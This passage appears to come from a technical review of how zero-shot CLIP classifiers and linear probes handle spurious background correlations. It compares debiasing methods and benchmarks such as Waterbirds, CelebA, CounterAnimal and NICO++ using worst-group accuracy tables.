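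The guessing version may also be fragile, since Ye and colleagues got only 39.1% from it with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Even with true labels, the shift raised ResNet-50 only to 53.0%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text direction for a background fits ResNet-50's image embeddings poorly. In their tests, an older method that edits only the text embeddings reached 64.8% with ResNet-50.

### Finding the background in the image embeddings

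If text is a poor guide to where the background lies, one can look for it in the image embeddings themselves. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* gets its 50 concepts by finding the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most and rotating them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. Text descriptions help identify the directions that represent scenery. If $y_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is the image's coordinate along it, dropping the set $B$ of background directions leaves

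$$u' = \sum_{j \notin B} z_j\, y_j .$$

With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removing the directions tied to scenery raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the removal, not the compression. On CelebA, removing the directions tied to gender raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding from all 50 directions had already given 74.9%, so the removal itself added only 0.2 points.

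Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, work inside the encoder. A Vision Transformer's output is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from its attention heads and other layers. They scored each contribution by how closely it follows the directions for places such as "beach" and "forest", and picked the ten most tied to location but not to birds. They then replaced each of these with its average $\bar c_i$ over the dataset:

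$$u' = u - \sum_{i \in S} (c_i - \bar c_i).$$

Averaging ten components of CLIP ViT-B/16 raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 74.4% on a regenerated version of Waterbirds whose backgrounds contain no birds. Zaazou and Thomas's ordinary probe reached only 61.6% on a ViT-B/16 that was also trained on LAION images and had almost the same zero-shot score. The test images differ, but averaging the components seems to correct this encoder better than an ordinary probe does.

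### Choosing a template for each image

Every method so far needs someone, or some language model, to say what the spurious attribute is. SAGE does not. Ye and colleagues take 80 general-purpose prompt templates and measure, for each image, how far apart the classes score under template $j$:

$$\sigma_j = \max_c \cos(u, v_c^j) - \min_c \cos(u, v_c^j).$$

The template with the largest separation classifies the image. The argument for this rule is that a template affected by the background gives the right and wrong classes similar scores, so a large separation is a sign of robustness. This is not obviously true, because with two classes the rule selects the template with the most lopsided scores, and a template that ties "landbird" closely to forest would give very lopsided scores for a duck in a forest. The evidence for the rule is that on CelebA, templates with larger separations tended to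 have better worst-group accuracy for all five encoders tested.

With ViT-L/14, SAGE raised worst-group accuracy from 27.6% to 47.8% on Waterbirds and from 74.0% to 83.9% on CelebA. A template picked at random averaged 39.6% and 80.4%, so more than half of the gain on each benchmark came from replacing a poor original template. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, SAGE scored 41.3%, lower than a random template's 45.8%.

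### Subtracting the response to the background

Dai and Joshi's projection subtracted a classifier's response to a scenery picture, but it needed a suitable picture. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, estimate the scenery from the image itself. They split a Vision Transformer's output into a contribution $r_j$ from each patch of the image. A patch that resembles none of the class prompts gets a high background weight $q_j$, and the weighted average

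$$b = \frac{\sum_j q_j r_j}{\sum_j q_j}$$

stands for the image with the object taken out. If $S(u, c)$ is the usual zero-shot score for class $c$, the corrected score is

$$S(u, c) - \hat\lambda\, S(b, c).$$

A second step estimates the object's embedding from the other patches and mixes it with many scenes. It averages the corrected scores over these mixtures and combines the average with the original image's corrected score. The scenes can be photographs from a separate dataset, backgrounds estimated from other images in the batch, or text descriptions.

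On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.5% to 85.7% with backgrounds from the batch, to 82.1% with separate photographs and to 80.8% with text. The best source of scenes depends on the encoder. With ViT-B/32, separate photographs gave 79.2%, batch backgrounds 71.8% and text 65.7%. The ablations report only average accuracy, so they don't show how much each step affects worst-group accuracy.

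This method doesn't need the name of the attribute, but it assumes that the attribute and the object occupy different patches. This assumption fits scenery better than gender, which is not confined to one part of a face. The method can also fail on scenery. On UrbanCars with ViT-B/16, accuracy on cars with the unusual background rose from 37.2% to at most 48.0%, no better than guessing between the two types of car.

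### Comparing with reference images

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, report some of the highest scores for a method described as zero-shot. They collect a small set of reference images for each group $g$ and measure how isolated a new image is from each set. If $\text{dist}_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference image, the measure is

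$$D_g(u) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o} \frac{\text{dist}_k(u)}{\text{dist}_k(o)},$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ nearest reference images $o$. A value well above 1 means that the image is unlike the group. The similarity $s_g$ to the group's prompt then becomes $s_g / D_g^{\lambda}$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

On Waterbirds, $\lambda$ is 10. If an image has $D = 1.1$ for one group and $D = 1.0$ for another, the first group's similarity shrinks by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. CLIP's similarities to two bird prompts seldom differ by that much, so the reference images probably determine most predictions. There are 56 reference images per group, including every waterbird on land in the training set. A version that guesses the backgrounds still appears to sort the reference images by their true class. Both versions are therefore closer to a nearest-neighbour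 classifier on a group-balanced sample than to a prompt, and DFR is the natural comparison.

With ViT-L/14, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 83.3%, or to 79.8% with guessed backgrounds. With ResNet-50 the scores were 75.1% and 63.7%, up from 35.4%. On CelebA with ViT-B/32 it made no improvement. (The paper's table also credits RoboShot with 69.6% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. The robustness gap printed next to it belongs to the 26.6% that Lu and colleagues reported, so this is almost certainly a copying error.)

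### Corrected prompts against probes

The main comparisons for RoboShot, the shifting method, SAGE, counterfactual calibration and density-aware translation include no linear probes. Zhang and Ré tested both zero-shot classifiers and linear probes. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, their zero-shot classifier with prompts naming the background scored 38 points below their ordinary linear probe.

Setlur and colleagues' results allow the fullest comparison. On Waterbirds, their prompt with an instruction to ignore the background scored nine points below the ordinary probe and about 30 below the linear heads trained on guessed or true groups. On CelebA, the same kind of prompt scored 32 points above the ordinary probe and only one to four points below those heads.

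For the other methods, the comparison has to cross papers. These are worst-group accuracies with ViT-L/14, before and after correction:

| Correction | Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction to ignore the attribute | Setlur and colleagues | 59.4 → 61.4 | 77.7 → 86.7 | name of the attribute |
| RoboShot | Adila and colleagues | 27.3 → 45.2 | 74.3 → 82.6 | a language model's advice |
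| SAGE | Ye and colleagues | 27.6 → 47.8 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 80 general templates |
| shift, guessed attribute | Lu and colleagues | 31.9 → 61.6 | 73.4 → 82.0 | name of the attribute |
| shift, true attribute | Lu and colleagues | 31.9 → 78.8 | 73.4 → 84.6 | attribute of every test image |
| counterfactual calibration | Peng and colleagues | 52.5 → 85.7 | – | other images in the batch |
| density-aware, guessed attribute | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9 → 79.8 | 73.4 → 84.9 | class labels, name of the attribute |
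| density-aware, true attribute | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9 → 83.3 | 73.4 → 84.9 | class and attribute labels |

On this encoder, ordinary probes have published scores of 66 to 72% on Waterbirds and 28 to 55% on CelebA, while DFR scores 86 to 90% on Waterbirds and 86 to 89% on CelebA.

On Waterbirds, zero-shot CLIP still scores below even an ordinary probe after most corrections that use no labels. Counterfactual calibration is the exception, and it matches the lower of the two DFR scores. But its prompt scored more than 20 points higher than most of the others before any correction, so some of its lead comes from the setup. Scores for PerceptionCLIP, which guesses the background and then names it in the prompt, also differ between setups. It scored 54.1% in tests by Lu and colleagues and 70.7% in tests by Peng and colleagues, with the same type of encoder.

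On CelebA, every corrected prompt in the table beats the best ordinary probe by at least 27 points and comes within about seven points of the best DFR score. The uncorrected prompts already had most of that lead over the ordinary probe, and the corrections add only 8 to 12 points.

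## Tests on natural photographs

Zero-shot CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests on natural photographs rather than on composite images like those in Waterbirds. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven datasets that share classes with ImageNet but take their images from other sources. They also trained a linear probe on the same kind of CLIP features, using ImageNet's training set, and tested it on the same seven datasets.

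### An ImageNet probe on unfamiliar pictures

The probe raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly. The changes differed a lot between collections:

| Collection | What it contains | Change from prompt to probe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs like the probe's training data | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure | a clear gain |
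| Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid | frames from videos | no significant change |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that ImageNet-trained networks get wrong | −1.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | sketches | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | household objects at odd angles and in odd places | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | −4.7 |

The four losses total 13.2 points, or 1.9 points averaged over seven collections. The gain on ImageNetV2 offsets some of this. If that gain was no larger than the 9.2 points gained on ImageNet itself, the average fell by between 0.6 and 1.9 points, so the probe lost little accuracy under shift. Radford and colleagues were surprised that the ImageNet gain, which they equate to about three years of progress on that benchmark, carried over to almost nothing except ImageNetV2, a near copy of ImageNet. They ask whether the gain came from exploiting spurious correlations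 and say they have no confident answer.

These collections can't isolate the effect of background, because each changes many things at once. The largest loss is on renditions, which differ from photographs mainly in style. The weights of a probe fitted to ImageNet come from photographs, whereas the text encoder was trained on captions of web pictures of every kind, including drawings. That difference alone could explain the losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. Sketches also tend to have little background for either classifier to use. ObjectNet comes closest to a background test, but it varies the angle of the object and of the camera as well as the room.

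Prompts also help on these collections because they can use each collection's own class names. Youtube-BB has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so a classifier limited to ImageNet's classes has to pool its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. A zero-shot classifier can use the word "person". Using each collection's own class names improved CLIP's average robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few collections. It added 2.3 points even on ObjectNet, whose classes mostly match ImageNet's.

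### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, so raw accuracy under shift mixes two things. Taori and colleagues (2020) separated them. They found that the accuracy $a'$ of ImageNet-trained models on shifted data follows their ordinary accuracy $a$ closely, along a straight line once both are on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{a'}{1-a'} \approx \alpha + \beta \log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

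Effective robustness is $a' - f(a)$, where $f(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that this line predicts from ordinary accuracy. They call any improvement in $a'$ relative robustness.

By this measure, zero-shot CLIP did very well. It shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on the shifted collections as on ImageNet. Fitting a linear probe on CLIP's features removed almost all of CLIP's advantage.

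A probe can lose effective robustness without losing accuracy on shifted data. Suppose, for illustration, that the line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.5. It would predict 42% accuracy under shift for a classifier with the prompt's actual ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, and 57% for one with the probe's actual 85.4%. If both classified a hypothetical 70% of the shifted images correctly, effective robustness would be 28 points for the prompt and 13 for the probe. A loss of effective robustness therefore shows that the probe's improvement is specific to ImageNet. It doesn't show that the probe has learned harmful patterns, though the small falls in the table suggest that it learned a few.

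Radford and colleagues also trained probes on 1 to 128 ImageNet examples per class, doubling the number each time. The probes' effective robustness fell as the number of examples increased, and zero-shot CLIP was more robust than a few-shot probe with the same ImageNet accuracy. These results fit the theory that training on task labels leads probes to learn patterns specific to the task's data, but they would fit equally well if the probes were learning ImageNet's photographic style or labelling conventions.

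### Probes compared with fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning a whole network usually beat a linear probe on data like the training set but did worse under large distribution shifts. They attribute this to the new classification layer, which begins with random weights. Its early errors cause training to change the encoder's features for the training images. Features that matter only for other kinds of images stay the same, so the final classifier no longer suits them. Fitting the linear layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network (LP-FT) avoids much of this damage.

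Wortsman and colleagues proposed another remedy, WiSE-FT, the same year in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*. It averages each weight of the fine-tuned network with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot one. On ImageNet and its variants, the averaged network kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning and did better under distribution shift than the fine-tuned network alone. The simplest case of the method is averaging the outputs of a probe and a prompt on frozen features.

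Neither result was about backgrounds, and both remedies turn out to depend on what the training data contain. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tried them on its pasted men and women, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Correlation | Encoder | Zero-shot | Probe | LP-FT | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | CLIP | 48.3 | 23.4 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| 95% | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 53.2 |
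| 100% | CLIP | 48.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 32.7 |
| 100% | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 36.1 |

When the spurious correlation was 95%, training the encoder as well helped a lot, presumably because the few exceptions improved its features. With no exceptions, training the encoder was useless, and averaging its weights with the original ones recovered only part of the zero-shot prompt's performance. So the rule that a frozen encoder is safer under distribution shift doesn't always hold for spurious correlations.

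### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that the older collections flatter CLIP. Researchers mostly designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks, and earlier work had found that some of the images were in CLIP's training data. They built CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's own weaknesses:

1. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people post sightings of wildlife, taking the animals' names from ImageNet.
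2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand, including ones where the animal was not the main thing in view.
3. They labelled each background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water, sky or "human".
4. They ran a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32, pre-trained on 400 million LAION images, with the prompt "A photo of" and the animal's name. It had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.
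5. They kept the animals whose accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

The dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. In the best-known example, CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees, and its accuracy on dung beetles fell from 56.9% on earth to 17.0% on a human hand.

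Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. The last column below gives the odds of a correct answer on easy photographs divided by the odds on hard ones.

| Encoder | Pre-training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 2.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 2.1 |
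| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 2.1 |

The model used to choose the groups has the largest drop, as expected, but the drops in the other models are far too large for the effect to be specific to that model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust and that curated data such as DataComp help, but that more data of the same kind do not. The odds ratios give weaker support for the first conclusion. With LAION-2B, going from ViT-B/16 to the much larger bigG halves the drop in percentage points but only lowers the odds ratio from 2.4 to 2.1. With OpenAI's data, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raises the odds ratio. A model that makes few errors anywhere can't have a large drop, so much of the apparent benefit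 of size may come from higher overall accuracy. If so, these results conflict less than they seem to with the survey by Sarridis and colleagues, which found that size did not help the worst group.

The most quoted finding is that ImageNet-trained networks lost less accuracy than CLIP between the two groups, the reverse of the earlier results. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial spurious features and found no extra robustness from the contrastive objective. This conflicts with Xue and colleagues' theory that detailed captions make contrastive training more robust.

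Comparing CLIP with ImageNet networks gives only limited evidence about linear probes. ImageNet networks learned both their features and their classifier weights from labels, whereas a probe on CLIP uses CLIP's own features. The results also depend on how the images were selected, since each test is hardest for the family of models used to build it. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that an ImageNet-trained network got wrong, and CLIP does comparatively well on it. ImageNet networks do comparatively well on CounterAnimal, which uses backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly.

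### What else differs between the groups

Photographs with different backgrounds can also differ in other ways. A vulture against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched. Photographs of dung beetles on a hand are probably of a different sort from those of dung beetles on the ground. If CLIP identifies perched vultures less accurately, the procedure will put them in the hard group whether or not the tree contributes to the errors.

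Chance also contributes a little to the measured drops. An average animal has about 159 easy photographs and 132 hard ones. If CLIP's true accuracy were 70% on both backgrounds, the measured accuracies would still differ by more than five points about a third of the time, and choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such a gap more likely. Most of the reported drops are much larger than five points, so the more serious objection is that the hard photographs may be difficult for reasons other than their background.

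Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested whether backgrounds caused the drop. They used a segmentation model to cut out the objects in each photograph, placed each one on plain grey, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged it. CLIP ViT-L/14 then classified the cutout. The drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have vanished if backgrounds caused all of it.

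This procedure chose the cutout that CLIP matched best to the correct answer, which a real user would not know. Choosing by the confidence of several CLIP models, without the answer, left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. More than half of the drop therefore seems to come from the animals being harder to recognise. The 6.5 points that disappeared may not all be due to scenery, because cropping also makes the animals more similar in size.

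Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the outline of the object as an extra input, and the gap only fell from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is weaker than it looks because the outline marks the object without removing the background from the image, so background reliance may still account for a good deal of the remaining gap.

Agarwal and colleagues reach a more extreme conclusion by blocking attention to parts of an image. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. By their test, the background caused 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones, while confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, accounted for about 60% of errors overall. The background therefore caused errors on 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this estimate, backgrounds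 explain only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two groups' error rates.

That figure is probably too low because it counts only errors, and familiar scenery can also widen the gap by producing correct answers. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly names a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams, by attending to the water. If CLIP fails on the same bird on a rock because the plumage is too hard to tell apart, their method attributes the error to similar species, even though the missing water would explain why CLIP succeeded on one photo and failed on the other. Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background from both groups, so their result reflects both the correct answers and the errors that backgrounds cause. The two results suggest that scenery accounts for between a tenth and a little under half of CounterAnimal's drop, depending on the encoder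 and the method of counting.

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They acknowledge that they biased the selection towards CLIP because they wanted to find what CLIP specifically had learned, and they cite the drops in other CLIP models as evidence that the patterns are general. This answers the charge that the benchmark only reflects the quirks of one network. It doesn't address pose or distance, because differences such as whether a vulture is perched are in the photographs themselves and can affect any encoder.

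Agarwal and colleagues instead propose COVAR, a benchmark that keeps the object and changes one thing at a time. It adds 11 versions of each of their 33,000 pictures of objects in edited surroundings: four sizes, two viewpoints, two flips, one shift, one crop and one rotation. With the originals, this makes 396,000 images. COVAR separates causes that CounterAnimal mixes, but it again uses synthetic pictures.

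### Training on photographs with a perfect correlation

Zaazou and Thomas used CounterAnimal to train classifiers as well as to test them. They picked two pairs of similar birds: brambling and bulbul, and ptarmigan and prairie chicken. In the training photographs, each species appears on only one kind of background, so the correlation between species and background is 100%.

In telling bramblings from bulbuls, SigLIP 2 with plain prompts classified 36.3% of the worst group correctly. Random guessing would get 50%, so the errors are systematic and come from the background, a badly placed threshold, or both. DIAL, which corrects zero-shot classifiers without using labels, raised the accuracy to 42.0%. The table compares DIAL with a classifier trained on the biased photographs by fitting a linear layer and then fine-tuning the encoder.

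| Birds | Encoder | Zero-shot with DIAL, worst group | LP-FT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| brambling, bulbul | CLIP | 61.6 | 23.2 |
| brambling, bulbul | SigLIP 2 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| ptarmigan, prairie chicken | CLIP | 51.3 | 19.2 |
| ptarmigan, prairie chicken | SigLIP 2 | 53.9 | 14.7 |

The trained classifier scores lower than the zero-shot method in every comparison, by 10 to 39 points. Its scores vary by five to nine points between training runs, so the SigLIP 2 result on the first pair is much less certain than the others. With the uncorrected prompt, the zero-shot lead in that result shrinks to four points, which is within the variation.

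LP-FT also fine-tunes the encoder, but this seems to matter little at this correlation strength. On the images with pasted birds and people at 100% correlation, fine-tuning always lowered the probe's worst-group score with these two encoders, but by about three points at most. The reversal that appears on Waterbirds when no training images break the correlation therefore probably holds for real photographs too.

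Criticism of CounterAnimal as a benchmark also applies here, in a different form. If the ptarmigans on one background differ from those on the other in pose or distance, those differences also correlate with the label in the training photographs, and the classifier can learn them. Its low score then can't be attributed to the background alone, although it still reflects reliance on features that don't define the species.

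*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests concept removal on datasets that include CounterAnimal, using small neural heads trained on frozen CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 features. It uses labelled examples to find a direction for an unwanted concept, projects that direction out, and measures how accuracy changes on images that never contained the concept. Across the benchmark, directions from a linear support vector machine were the best at detecting concepts, but removing them still changed accuracy on those other images, often more than removing directions found with sparse autoencoders did. This suggests that a background direction fitted to labels also carries other information, so removing it from a photograph's embedding may have side effects.

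### Vehicles in different settings

*NICO++* (2022) groups photographs of everyday objects by setting, such as grass, water, rock, autumn or dim light. Some settings, such as dim light, change how the object itself looks as well as its background. A ResNet-18 trained on six settings averaged 68.4% on four others, with results from 63.9% to 72.3% across those four.

NICO++ avoids two of the problems above because its objects were not pasted in and its settings were not chosen by looking at CLIP's errors. Peng and colleagues found that correcting for the background improved zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy on NICO, a separate, earlier collection of objects against varied backgrounds. The improvement was especially large for classes such as cats and sheep that depend strongly on their setting.

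Zaazou and Thomas turned NICO++ into four tasks: telling cars from trucks, cars from buses, ships from sailboats, and bicycles from motorbikes. The correlation in training is again perfect. In one task, every car is on grass and every truck is on water. With plain prompts, CLIP scored 56.5% on the worst group for cars and trucks, and SigLIP 2 scored 61.7% on the worst group for cars and buses. Unlike on Waterbirds, awkward class names can't explain these scores, because the classes are everyday words that appear in many captions. But many photographs show only part of a vehicle, which makes some errors unavoidable.

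When Zaazou and Thomas retrained the CLIP encoder to ignore backgrounds, the probe improved much more than the prompt, which shows that the probe had depended more on the background. It had been fitted to photographs in which class and background were perfectly correlated. For cars and trucks, the probe's worst-group accuracy rose by 30 points, while the prompt's rose by less than seven, from 56.5% to 63.1%. The retraining used no pictures of trucks, so training on trucks does not explain the probe's gain.

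Results on the same collection are very different when the training photographs are varied. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) holds out two settings at a time, such as autumn and rock, and trains on the rest, so each kind of object appears in several settings. It reports average accuracies of 97.5% with CLIP and 95.7% with a ResNet-50. These averages could hide low accuracy on some groups, and the models are more elaborate than linear probes. Still, new settings seem to reduce a trained classifier's accuracy much less when its training photographs don't tie each kind of object to one setting.
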